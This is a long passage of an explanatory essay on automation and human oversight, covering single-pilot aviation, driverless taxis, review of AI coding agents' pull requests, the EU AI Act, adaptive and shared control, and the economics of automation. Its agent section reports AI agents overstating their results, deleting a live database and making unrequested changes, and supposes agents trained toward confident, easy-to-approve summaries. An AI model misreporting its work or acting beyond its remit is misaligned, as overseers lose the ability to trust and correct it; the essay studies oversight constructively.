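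The resting pilot is a poor backup when an emergency needs a fast response. People can be groggy for up to 35 minutes after waking, and Rutten and colleagues doubt that pilots in an emergency would obey a rule to stay out of decisions for a fixed time after waking. If the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, a sleeping pilot has perhaps 15 seconds to wake up, understand what has happened and put on a mask. The pilot at the controls also could not leave to use the toilet while the other sleeps, and healthy pilots go about every two hours.

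The study did not show that flying this way is more dangerous. One of the simulator experiments was small and found no effect of grogginess on crews' performance, and manufacturers had not given the researchers details of their planned systems. But the manufacturers were responsible for showing that flying this way is equally safe. AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops* reports that the regulator has paused its work on rules until cockpits improve.

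Waymo eliminated the driver's mistakes by removing the driver, whereas the airline proposal keeps a pilot who can make mistakes and removes the colleague who catches them. The aircraft would fail about as often as before, but recovery would be less likely. Even if a system might one day be safer with no one in control, it is not necessarily safer with one person than with two.

### What the successes share

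The successful systems all work within set limits. A metro train runs on a closed track, the F-16's system performs one manoeuvre, and Waymo chooses which streets its cars use. These limits exclude most situations, so the designers did not need to build a machine that could handle everything.

They also have a safe way to stop, or something close to it. A train can brake and wait. An F-16 cannot stop in the air, but a climb gives the pilot time to wake up. Stopping a taxi is usually safe for its passenger, but it can endanger others, such as a patient in an ambulance stuck behind it.

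Failures should also be obvious. Bainbridge thought gradual decline was a bad quality in a machine because it makes failures hard to notice, although lists of human strengths sometimes include declining gradually under strain instead of breaking down. The Yokohama train was dangerous because its controls kept operating normally despite the fault, whereas a train that stands still with a fault light on is a nuisance. Errors in hurricane forecasts are less visible, but they all become clear within days, when the forecasts can be compared with the actual weather.

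Finally, the evidence has to come from a large amount of operation. If human drivers have 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, a driverless fleet would need about 250 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that its rate is lower. Waymo can collect that many miles because it has many cars and most of their crashes are minor. Airliners crash so rarely, and kill so many people when they do, that no regulator could let airlines remove a pilot first and count the accidents afterwards. Regulators would need records, from flights with both pilots awake, of how often one pilot caught something that neither the other pilot nor the aircraft had detected.

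## Can people oversee AI agents that do most of the work?

Waymo's remote helpers mostly answer questions from stuck cars. People who use AI agents answer questions too, but they also have to check the finished work. Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to add a "forgot password" page to a website. The agent reads the existing code, drafts a plan, edits several files, runs tests and fixes whatever fails. It then submits a pull request, a proposed set of changes that someone can merge into the product or reject.

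The developer has a role at each stage. Before the agent starts, the developer can set limits, such as files it may not delete. While the agent works, it may ask the developer for permission to install software or run a risky command. Afterwards, the developer reads through the changes for mistakes and decides whether to merge them.

Checking an agent's code differs from watching a power plant, where operators know roughly what the pressure should be. There are countless ways to write a password page, and some that work perfectly in a demonstration would let a stranger into someone else's account. The agent can write the page faster than the developer can read it, and faulty code may look as tidy as good code. The agent's own report of its work may not help much. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether agents could discover a machine-learning technique as good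 as one researchers had recently published. The best attempts achieved 15 per cent of the human-made improvement, and Owen and Bye warn in the subtitle that AI "will claim otherwise".

The developer's job is easier than the operator's in one respect, because a pull request can wait. The copilots of flight 447 had seconds to respond, while a reviewer can take hours to run the code and consult a colleague. The developer loses this advantage when an agent works directly on a live system, where it may delete a database before anyone has reviewed its actions.

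### What developers do in practice

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about how they supervised coding agents. Nearly all used agents several times a week. The developers did much of this supervision before the agent wrote any code. They listed forbidden actions, agreed a plan with the agent and split large jobs into small ones that they could test separately. One developer had learned "as a hard lesson" not to leave an agent alone with a whole project, because it made a technical decision in one place and contradicted it hours later.

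The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked, and most looked at its reasoning only when something prompted them to, such as an unusually long run. When they stepped in, their corrections often failed. One developer usually had to stop the agent, rewrite the instructions and start again.

Developers were left to review the code at the end, which was hard because they hadn't written it. One developer spent quite a while working out where to change a font size. If a reviewer asked the agent to fix one fault, it might also change other parts of the code, so the reviewer had to read everything again.

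The developers coped by taking shortcuts:

- They judged the agent's plan and assumed that it had followed the plan.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the changes and the agent's summary for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know. One shipped a feature in Go, a programming language he or she had not known a month before, and said the lines "looked legit".

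Dhanorkar and colleagues fairly regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, but they aren't all equally safe. Tests are good evidence if someone who understands the task wrote them. If the agent wrote both the code and the tests, both may reflect the same misunderstanding of the request, and the tests will pass anyway. Trusting the agent on unfamiliar subjects is the most worrying shortcut, because reviewers are least able to notice mistakes there.

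The study did not measure how many errors these developers missed. Twelve of the 17 also worked at the researchers' own company, and they gave their agents fairly small tasks. But other experienced users have similar worries. Of the 21 surveyed in *Hedwig* (2026), 13 were concerned about subtle bugs that pass review and 12 about losing their own understanding of the code. Eleven wanted the agent to check in at important milestones rather than at every step.

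### Does using agents make people worse at overseeing them?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that it does, and sum up their position as "oversight degrades the overseer". They apply Bainbridge's argument to agents and then add a step of their own. The steps have quite different support:

| Step | Evidence about agents | Evidence from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| People who face constant approval requests stop reading them properly | Users' and companies' accounts | Research on automation bias |
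| People lose track of what the agent has done | Interviews with developers | Experiments on the out-of-the-loop problem |
| People lose, or never acquire, the skills to judge the work | Interviews and self-reports | Studies of chatbots, aviation and medicine |
| Careless approvals then train agents to produce work that is easy to approve | None; they present it as a possibility | Research on chatbots that flatter their users |

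The second step has the best support, although the direct evidence is mostly Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviews, and Samir Passi co-wrote both papers. One would also expect it, because people don't have an author's memory of code they didn't write.

The third step is less certain. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, point out that the study had 54 participants and that a published comment has since documented problems with its analysis. They also cite reviews of classroom studies in which calculators improved pupils' skills. Generative AI might be different because it composes the answer as well as doing the arithmetic, but they treat this as a hypothesis. Shen and Tamkin's finding that programmers learned less with an AI assistant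 supports the concern about beginners, but it comes from a single session.

Using an agent is also different from overseeing it. A developer who carefully reads forty pull requests a month gets plenty of practice at reading code, the skill review requires. The argument that overseers lose their skills applies best to people who approve code without reading it, and they would be poor overseers even with their skills intact. To show that oversight itself erodes skill, researchers would have to test the same reviewers repeatedly over months, with and without agents.

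The last step would be the most serious if it happened. Developers train many language models on human feedback, and they may judge agents partly by how often users approve the agents' work. A tired reviewer approves a confident summary more readily than a long list of doubts. If developers count that approval as success in training, later agents may write more confident summaries whether or not their work has improved. Companies could guard against this by checking a sample of approved work and withholding the training reward when an approval was wrong.

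### What the review records show

Interviews can't show how common careless review is, but software companies record every change and who commented on it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed these records for 802 developers at one company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The average active developer went from 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026, and by then the company labelled about 90 per cent of pull requests as written by AI.

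The company also had more developers by then, so the total number of pull requests roughly tripled, while the number of reviewers grew by only half. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share in which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The share that AI programs reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

These percentages understate the change because the total number of pull requests was also growing. If they cover the same period as that growth, the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

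The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while silent approvals roughly doubled. This could reflect approval fatigue, but a reviewer with a fixed amount of time and twice as many requests would produce the same figures without being more tired or trusting. A silent approval can also follow a careful reading that found nothing wrong.

Reviewers at this company were not more lenient towards AI either, as review became thinner for all pull requests, whether or not they were labelled as AI-written. When He and colleagues compared pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written drew about 9 per cent more human comments and were about as likely to get a human review.

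*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar pattern across 224 organisations. Reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code have fallen by about half since early 2024, for both human and AI work. Longer pull requests may explain part of the fall, since three comments on 60 lines is half the rate of three comments on 30. A second person reviewed AI pull requests less often than human ones, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap vanished when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so a few prolific users of agents may account for it.

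Other records suggest that reviewers choose which changes to examine closely. Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* that agents' pull requests on security matters had a median review time of 3.92 hours, compared with about seven minutes (0.11 hours) for the rest. These times may include waiting as well as reading. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that agents' pull requests are merged faster on average than people's, but those from four of the five agents it studied drew more comments. Short-staffed reviewers are right to concentrate on dangerous changes if they can recognise them, but a change to a password page, for example, may look as if it only affects layout.

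The best argument that thinner review did no harm is that the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier one, known as reverts, fell slightly. Developers who merged AI-written code were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same part of the product over the next two weeks.

A revert happens when somebody notices a problem, traces it to a particular change and undoes that change instead of repairing it. These figures would therefore have shown a flood of code that broke the product at once, but not a security hole that no attacker has found, or code that works but that nobody understands well enough to alter next year. Developers also opened 2.6 times as many bug fixes as before, compared with 1.8 times as many pull requests overall, but He and colleagues could not tell whether the extra fixes were for old bugs or new ones.

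They conclude that there was no sudden drop in quality, and the data don't support a stronger conclusion. One possible explanation is that the missing reviews had never caught much. If so, the company lost less protection than the percentages suggest, but its developers may now know less about each other's code, since they learn about it partly by reviewing it.

### Human oversight in law

Lawmakers often rely on a human overseer to make AI safe. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being aware of automation bias and being able to override the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. "High-risk" covers uses such as hiring and credit scoring, so these articles would normally apply to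 an agent that rejects job applicants but not to one that writes a web page.

The Act, as passed in 2024, set these duties to begin in August 2026 for most high-risk uses. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

The articles require roughly the right things, but Gan and Gan note that the Act doesn't specify how overseers are to stay competent once AI does the routine work. It also doesn't specify how to verify that they could manage if part of the system became unavailable. A company could appoint and train a well-qualified overseer without ever finding out whether that person catches problems.

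Ben Green found this weakness in many earlier policies. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 of them and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies require. Green argues that the policies also do harm, because they let governments adopt faulty algorithms on the promise that someone will correct them. The overseer then becomes what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. Green proposes that agencies justify using an algorithm at all, and show evidence that people can oversee it, before they adopt it.

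His review concerned government algorithms, many of which give an official a score or a recommendation. Agents produce far more to check, so there is little reason to expect that merely requiring a person to be involved would work better for them. But agents' work is sometimes easier to test, since a developer can run a program repeatedly, while nobody can rerun a parole decision to see how a different choice would have turned out.

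### Testing, staffing and authority

Green's finding is about untested oversight and leaves open whether tested oversight would work. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the reviewer finds them. This would measure the share of errors that people miss, which is missing from all the studies above. If a reviewer finds 12 of 20 planted errors, the best estimate of the catch rate is 60 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 36 to 81 per cent. If a team pools 200 planted errors and finds 120, the interval narrows to roughly 53 to 67 per cent.

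The planted errors have to resemble real ones, and somebody must remove any the reviewer misses before they reach customers. Employers may also be tempted to use the results in performance reviews, a practice Mitchell and colleagues warn about. Reviewers who fear for their jobs might look for planted errors and neglect everything else.

Staffing matters as well, and it may cost less than companies assume. If a careful review at the company that He and colleagues studied took 15 minutes in early 2025 (an invented figure), each developer's 21 pull requests a month needed about five hours of review. By April 2026, each developer had 44 a month, and the median one was about three-quarters longer. If review time grows in proportion to length, those needed about 19 hours. On these assumptions, thin review was partly a choice, because the company could have kept reviewing carefully by adding 14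 hours a month for each developer, less than two working days, in return for twice the output.

The target encouraged that choice because it counted only merged pull requests, so a reviewer who rejected a doubtful change made the team look slower. He and colleagues recommend setting targets for the coverage and depth of review as well as for output, and deciding in advance which changes can go through without human review. Mitchell and colleagues would also separate the roles, so that nobody approves work they benefit from approving. This is hard to do with agents, because the developer who asked for the password page usually understands the request best and also most wants it finished.

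These measures are still proposals, and Mitchell and colleagues report no experiment with them. The nearest working precedent is the US nuclear industry, where operators must regularly work in the control room and pass a test every year. But a nuclear plant changes slowly, and its operators can practise for a known list of abnormal events. Coding agents change every few months, so a reviewer who was good at catching an earlier version's mistakes would need to be tested again.

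### Do better agents shrink the problem or move it?

The number of errors that reach customers depends on how much the agents produce, how often they make mistakes and what share of those mistakes reviewers miss. If a company's output triples and its reviewers miss the same share as before, the agents would have to make a third as many errors per change to keep the total from rising. They may well manage that, and customers would then get three times as much software with the same number of errors.

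Better agents can shrink the problem, but people respond by giving them larger jobs. The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed could mostly leave their agents unwatched because the tasks were small. An agent that works alone for a day makes many more decisions between checks, and a wrong assumption in the first hour can affect everything after it.

Some of the difficulty also moves to the start of the job. One interviewed developer imagined never reading an agent's code again. People would take full responsibility for the test cases and accept any code that passed. This would save a lot of reading, but somebody would have to think of every case that matters, including a stranger asking to reset another person's password. Like reviewing code, writing these tests is hard because people have to imagine what could go wrong.

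Margondai and colleagues expect human work to shift towards specifying tasks and verifying results. They find the shift in experiments but hardly at all in labour-market data so far. This division of work resembles the left-over principle, but people will keep part of the work of specifying however good the agents become. Only the website's owner, for example, can decide how much inconvenience customers should accept for better security. Mitchell and colleagues argue that even well-aligned agents will need oversight, because different users want conflicting things and an agent that serves one of them perfectly can still fail another.

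The other way to reduce the burden is to have AI check the work of AI, which the company in He and colleagues' study already does for most pull requests. How much a human reviewer then adds depends on which errors the AI reviewer misses. In a made-up example, an agent makes 100 errors and an AI reviewer catches 80. A person who catches half of the remaining 20 removes another ten. But the remaining errors may be the ones that look most like good code, and a person who catches only a tenth of them removes two. In that case, the person's time would probably be better spent on the tests.

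Two AI systems may also make the same mistake. One of the interviewed developers gave two agents the same prompt and felt more confident when their answers matched. Agreement is good evidence only if the agents tend to make different mistakes. If the request was ambiguous, both may have misread it. A colleague who knows what the customer wanted would then be a more useful check than a third agent.

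An AI reviewer can also fail without anyone noticing. Gan and Gan mention that code can compile even when the security scanner has failed to analyse it, so a team can keep shipping software without knowing that a check is missing. But the person overseeing an AI reviewer doesn't have to read everything it reads. They can plant errors each week and count how many it finds, which is much less work than reviewing thousands of pull requests and likely to be less monotonous.

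Machines can check the human reviewers too, as Fitts and colleagues recommended for air traffic control in 1951. Mitchell and colleagues describe "guardian agents" that would alert a reviewer who seems to have stopped paying attention, for example one who approves changes faster even as they get more complicated.

Whether to keep a person in the review therefore depends on the change. One of the interviewed developers already lets the agent "run wild" on prototypes, where a bug does little harm and puts nobody's account at risk. For the password page, the company should test how many planted faults get past the AI reviewer alone, and how many get past the AI and a person together. If adding the person doesn't reduce the number, their review isn't making accounts safer.

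## What does designing automation to support people involve, and why is it not the default?

If a reviewer adds nothing to a machine's checks, a company can remove the reviewer or give that person a better job. Designers of automation meant to support people try to do the second. They have developed several methods, some with much better evidence than others.

### Planning the person's job first

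Complementary allocation starts with the job a person will have and fits the machinery to it. Grote, Waefler and colleagues (2002), in *The Theoretical Rationale of the STSD Tool*, describe a Swiss method of this kind called KOMPASS. Designers and the people who will do the work judge a proposed system together, at three levels:

- Person and machine: can the operator see what the process is doing, predict it and influence it?
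- The individual job: is it a complete task, with some planning, some variety and a chance to learn?
- The work group: can its members deal with a disturbance where it starts?

Suppose a factory buys a computer-controlled machine that cuts metal parts. Under the left-over principle, an engineer writes the cutting programs in an office, while the operator loads metal, removes the parts and calls the engineer when something goes wrong. With KOMPASS, the factory might instead have the operator also adjust the programs, set up the machine and measure the parts. The machine does the same amount of cutting in both cases, but an operator who has set the cutting speed is more likely to recognise a worn tool.

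The thinking behind KOMPASS goes back to around 1950, when researchers from the Tavistock Institute in London studied why productivity had fallen after British coal mines brought in new machinery. Miners had previously worked in small groups. Each miner could do several jobs, and the group shared the pay for all the coal it produced. With the new machinery, they worked in large shifts of specialists, each paid for one task. When one task ran into trouble, the miners on the next had neither the skills nor a reason to help.

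The mines had changed their machinery, pay and organisation together, so the study can't show how much the division of work mattered by itself. The KOMPASS criteria rest mostly on psychological theories of control and motivation. They are sensible questions to ask about a job, but they are not evidence that factories using them do better.

### Automation as a team player

*Ten challenges for making automation a team player in joint human-agent activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) starts from how people work together. Members of a good team agree, usually without discussing it, to pursue shared goals and to warn the others if they are dropping out. They can predict what their colleagues will do and redirect them when priorities change. They also maintain common ground, which is their shared knowledge and assumptions.

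Common ground takes work. During an army exercise that Klein and colleagues observed, an important event appeared on a large shared display. The brigade commander called one of his staff to make sure the staff member had noticed it, because the commander couldn't tell from the display.

Automation often does this badly, as the silent autopilots in Norman's examples did. The usual remedy is an alarm set to a fixed limit, but Klein and colleagues say such alarms tend to go off too early or too late.

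Klein and colleagues offered their requirements as research problems, and thought no machine then foreseeable could fully meet them. Some of the requirements also conflict, since a machine that adapts to its user becomes harder for the user to predict. The signalling they require also takes time that people could spend on the task. Language models have made it much easier to give a machine instructions and ask about its plans, though an agent's account of its own work can be wrong.

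### Adaptive automation

Adaptive automation shifts tasks between the person and the machine while they work. The trigger may be a change in the situation, a measurement such as heart rate, or a model's prediction that the operator will soon have too much to do. Inagaki gives the example of Aegis, a naval weapons system. Depending on the mode, the crew controls everything, the system prepares a weapon and a person presses the fire button, or the system defends the ship by itself because there is no time for anyone to respond.

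Tasks can also shift from the automation back to people, to keep them alert. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, had participants steer and manage fuel in a flight simulation for three half-hour sessions while an automatic routine monitored the engines. For the first 40 minutes, everyone was poor at noticing the routine's failures. One group then monitored the engines by hand for ten minutes. In a second group, only the participants who had been doing badly did so, and a control group kept the routine throughout. Once the routine had taken over again, the first two groups detected significantly more failures.

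Ten minutes of manual work is a much more practical remedy than making the automation less reliable. But the experiment followed people for only 40 minutes afterward, so it doesn't show how often a power station should repeat the exercise.

A harder question is who should decide when a task passes between person and machine. An overloaded person has little attention left to ask a machine for help. In experiments that Inagaki reviews, people sometimes did better when they switched on the automation themselves, but letting the computer control the switching seemed to work better when the workload jumped unexpectedly. Tired participants were also less likely to use the automation when they were supposed to.

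*Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025) compared voluntary and forced handovers in a laboratory test with 24 US Army aviators. When handovers were voluntary, the aviators understood the situation much better and were better at judging how far to trust the automation. The experiment also tested displays that explained what the automation was doing and why. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, these explanations increased the aviators' workload and made them worse at handling several tasks at once. The best combination was a voluntary handover with no explanation.

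Vogl and colleagues recommend that automation explain itself on request or in selected phases of a flight, not constantly as Klein and colleagues' requirements might suggest. Vogl and colleagues compared adaptive designs only with each other, so their experiment doesn't show that any of them is better than an ordinary autopilot.

A design for air traffic control combines both ways of starting a handover. Veyrié, Hurter and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control*, describe an assistant with three modes. The first only monitors and informs, the second recommends an action and waits for approval, and the third starts the action but lets the controller veto it. The assistant handles only non-critical tasks, and the controller always keeps the aircraft apart. Veyrié and colleagues developed these limits in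 workshops with expert controllers, and report design requirements rather than performance gains. Even a good version would add a task, because the controller has to keep track of which mode the assistant is in, as the crew at San Francisco failed to do with their aircraft's automation.

### Steering together

Alternatively, the person and the machine can do the same task at the same time. In haptic shared control, a motor gently turns the steering wheel towards the path the car has calculated, and the driver can feel this and push back. In *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022) set out a debate they had held in front of students for about ten years. Abbink argues for sharing control, de Winter argues for trading it, and Petermeijer looks for common ground.

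Abbink argues that drivers who can feel through their hands what the car is about to do stay involved and notice its limits. In a simulator study by Flemisch and colleagues, the automation failed without warning just before a curve. Drivers who had been sharing control stayed in their lane, while all those who had handed over the steering ran off the road.

De Winter replies that a complete failure at the worst possible moment is rare, and that one should also count the emergencies that automation handles better than people. He uses a simulator experiment by Bhardwaj and colleagues in which the car had to swerve to avoid a pedestrian. Suppose the automation steers correctly in 99 per cent of such emergencies and into oncoming traffic in the other 1 per cent. From the experiment's results, de Winter calculates:

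| Who steers in the emergency | Collisions per 1,000 emergencies |
|---|---|
| Automation alone | 10 |
| Driver and automation, strong guidance | 55 |
| Driver and automation, weak guidance | 228 |

The automation avoided every collision when it worked, so all ten of its collisions happened when it steered the wrong way. With shared control, drivers also collided when the guidance was correct, because they still had to steer.

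The calculation leaves out ordinary driving, with nothing to swerve around. Suppose a driver meets one such emergency every 10,000 hours (an invented figure). Automation alone would then prevent one more collision than strong guidance about every 220,000 hours. If the automation also caused crashes more often than that by swerving for no reason, and drivers sharing control could have prevented those crashes, the advantage would disappear. Flemisch's and Bhardwaj's experiments are both sound within their scope, but a designer also needs to know how often each situation occurs.

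Support also has pitfalls. De Winter cites a simulator study in which drivers on a narrow road stayed slightly closer to the middle of the lane with shared control than by hand, averaging 7.4 centimetres away instead of 8.7. But they drove faster with the help, at 113 kilometres per hour instead of 106. Reducing the guidance at high speed prevented the increase in speed. People may also learn less when something guides their movements, so shared control might not protect skills as well as its supporters hope.

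If the driver tries to change lanes while the system is steering to stay in the lane, they push against each other through the wheel. When the driver is already following the system's intended path, the wheel exerts hardly any force, so the driver may not be able to feel whether the system is on.

Petermeijer adds that drivers can hold the wheel while thinking about something else, and finds little evidence that physical involvement keeps people mentally involved. In his own test-track experiment, the same software steered a car close past a parked one under both shared and traded control. Drivers preferred sharing control, although they felt the wheel resist when they corrected the steering. He concludes that trading control suits simple environments, or cars that can bring themselves to safety, while sharing it suits moderately complex environments where the system's limits are unclear.

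What counts as "complex" keeps changing, though. Petermeijer expected city centres to be too difficult even for shared control, but driverless taxis now work in several of them. Abbink's own rule, which is easier to apply, is to trade control once the manufacturer accepts responsibility for what the car does, and to share it as long as the driver is responsible.

### Guarding against mistakes

Automatic emergency braking leaves all the driving to a person and acts only when a crash is about to happen. This is close to the 1951 proposal that machines should monitor people. It also has better field evidence than most forms of support. Cicchino (2017), of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, found that collision warnings alone reduced the rate at which cars hit the vehicle in front by 27 per cent, and warnings combined with automatic braking reduced it by 50 per cent. Much of the benefit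 apparently came from braking without waiting for the driver to respond.

Abbink and de Winter disagree about which side automatic emergency braking supports. De Winter counts it as a success for traded control, since the car takes over the brakes. Abbink leaves it out of the debate because it does something drivers cannot do in the time available, and because nobody keeps a foot on the accelerator and trusts the car to stop. However it is classified, drivers stay in practice and normally don't rely on the automatic brake, so this kind of system avoids most of the problems Bainbridge described.

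A guard can still act on false information, as MCAS did. Inagaki considered an engine failure during takeoff, when pilots have a second or two to decide whether to stop. The sensor may give a false reading, and the pilots may misread the situation. Inagaki modelled the risks mathematically and concluded that whether the pilot or the computer should decide depends on the aircraft's speed and how far each can be trusted at that moment.

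In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman treats automation and human control as separate dimensions and argues that a device can have a lot of both. One of his examples is a pump that gives pain relief to hospital patients. The patient presses a button to get a dose, and the pump measures it out and blocks further doses until enough time has passed.

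Sheridan raised the opposing view in 1995, when he asked whether a system is automatic only to the extent that it is not centred on people. De Winter takes up the argument against shared control, which he calls an oxymoron. He has a point about any single decision, because when a patient presses the button too soon, either the patient or the pump determines whether a dose is given. But Shneiderman is right about the device as a whole, because the patient decides when to ask for relief and the pump enforces the limit. High automation and high control can coexist if they apply to different decisions, but the designer still faces the old problem of dividing those decisions between person and machine.

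### Can human factors make things worse?

In *The ironies of human factors*, Erik Hollnagel and Sidney Dekker apply Bainbridge's argument to her own field. Human-factors specialists mostly rely on training, procedures, design and automation. Hollnagel and Dekker think all four treat people's variability as a fault, although people use that variability to make up for what designers failed to foresee.

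Procedures are the clearest case, because people write them for work as they imagine it, and actual work always differs. During the fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988, many workers followed the emergency procedure by waiting in the accommodation block and died there, while most survivors found their own way to the sea.

A system meant to save labour can create new work. Hollnagel and Dekker cite a study of operating theatres that had received a new system for monitoring patients during heart surgery. Its standard screens did not suit the work, so before each operation technicians had to label and adjust the channels and call up a particular window. Staff came to call this the "normal" screen, although someone had to rebuild it every time.

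The same objection applies to several of the designs above. Adaptive automation depends on somebody's model of when an operator has too much to do, and Inagaki warns that a rule made for an average operator may suit neither those with attention to spare nor those already at their limit. The objection applies less to KOMPASS because it involves workers in the design.

Hollnagel and Dekker go too far if they mean that reducing variability usually backfires. Strauch credits better procedures and training with part of the improvement in airline safety, and pilots should not improvise the order in which they lower the wheels. Hollnagel and Dekker's practical advice is better than their general claim. They suggest asking workers what obstacles the organisation has put in their way, and what is the "stupidest thing" they have to do to make a system work.

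### So-so automation

Even where support works well, a company may earn more by replacing people. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo pointed out in *Automation and New Tasks* (2019) that automation has two opposite effects on the demand for labour. It lowers demand by displacing people from a task, and raises it by making production cheaper, which leaves money to spend on other things that people produce. They call a machine "so-so" if it is just good enough to replace people but hardly more productive than the people it replaces.

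Suppose a supermarket has ten cashiers who cost $40,000 a year each, and it can buy self-service checkouts that cost $39,000 a year for each cashier they replace. The shop would serve the same number of customers and save $10,000 a year in total, so the economy would gain $10,000 while ten people lost jobs worth $400,000. If the checkouts cost only $10,000 a year for each cashier, the same ten people would lose their jobs, but the shop would save $300,000, which could pay for several new jobs if it were spent elsewhere. In both cases, some of the money for the checkouts also pays the people who build and repair them, so the overall loss of work is smaller than ten jobs.

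A machine that works very well can be better for workers in general than a mediocre one. A mediocre machine may also save less than it appears to. With self-checkout, for example, customers scan their own shopping, and the apparent savings leave out their time.

Taxes can make it profitable to replace a worker with a machine that uses more resources than the worker did. Suppose a cashier costs a shop $40,000 a year before employment taxes, which add $4,000, and self-checkouts are untaxed. Replacing the cashier with a checkout that costs $42,000 a year then saves the shop $2,000, but without the taxes it would lose $2,000. Acemoglu and Restrepo, with Andrea Manera, estimated in 2020 that the United States taxed labour at more than 25 per cent and equipment and software at roughly 5 to 10 per cent.

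One weakness of the argument is that it relies on a machine's performance at a single moment. Early versions are often so-so, and companies that buy them may fund later improvements. A regulator who had blocked every machine that barely outperformed a worker would have blocked some that eventually did far better.

### The Turing trap

Erik Brynjolfsson argues in *The Turing Trap* (2022) that developers too often try to build machines that imitate people. The title refers to Alan Turing's test, which a machine passes if a judge cannot tell its answers from a person's. Workers have less bargaining power when machines can replace them. The trap is that if this happens to most workers, they may also lose the political influence they would need to change it. People who use machines to do things neither could do alone are still needed, so they can bargain for a share of the gains.

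Brynjolfsson also argues that imitating people limits the gains from automation. If somebody had automated all the work of ancient Greece, the Greeks would have had plenty of pots and tunics without any effort, but no modern medicine.

Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb replied in *Do we want less automation?* (2023) that automating one person's skill can support somebody else. London taxi drivers used to need years to memorise the city's streets. Satellite navigation automated that skill, so many people who had never learned the streets could drive for a living, and the drivers who had learned them lost an advantage. An older example from the economist James Bessen supports their argument. After cash machines spread in the United States, the average city bank branch needed about 13 tellers instead of 20, but branches became cheaper to run and banks opened many more.

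The reply shows that a designer's intention does not reliably predict what happens to wages. Automation designed to support people can also reduce employment. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found in *Generative AI at Work* (2025) that customer-service agents resolved about 15 per cent more problems an hour when an AI assistant suggested replies. At that rate, a company with 100 agents and a fixed number of customers would need only about 87. But Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb are writing about who gets work, not whether the people who remain can cope when the machine fails.

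### Who pays for the rare failure?

A company that removes people usually gets the savings at once, while others may bear much of the cost of a later accident. Consider a chemical plant that saves $100,000 a year by removing an operator from the night shift. Suppose this raises the yearly chance of a $50 million accident from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 250, and that the company would pay $20 million of the damage and its neighbours the rest. (The numbers are invented.)

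| | Average effect per year |
|---|---|
| Wages saved by the company | +$100,000 |
| Added accident costs to the company | −$60,000 |
| Added accident costs to the neighbours | −$90,000 |

The company gains $40,000, while society as a whole loses $50,000. The manager who made the decision has an even better deal, because a manager who stays for five years has a 98 per cent chance of leaving before any accident and can claim credit for half a million dollars in savings.

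The company won't discover the mistake from the plant's own record either, because ten years without an accident would be 99 per cent likely with the operator and 96 per cent likely without. Grote and colleagues complain that companies which allocate work by cost ignore whatever is hard to price, such as know-how. This company knows exactly what it pays in wages, but would need centuries of its own data to put a price on the operator's contribution.

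Abbink cites a study in which people read about a crash after a car's automation suddenly failed. They blamed the driver, who could in principle have prevented the crash, more than the manufacturer or the lawmakers. A manufacturer that expects customers to take the blame has less reason to pay for a design that keeps drivers alert.

The same arithmetic can hide the benefits of replacing people. If the night operator had been more likely to cause an accident than to prevent one, ten years without an accident would not have revealed that either. A company may also keep people in jobs where they do harm because it fears that an accident caused by a machine could be in the news for weeks.

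The designer often has little influence over any of this by the time work starts on the controls. *Function allocation in complex systems* argues that function allocation should therefore concern the people who commission and pay for a system as well as those who design it. An insurer is in a better position than a single plant to see the cost. Among 1,000 plants like the one above, it would expect one accident a year if all kept their night operators and four if none did. It could charge for the difference if it knew which plants had removed their operators.
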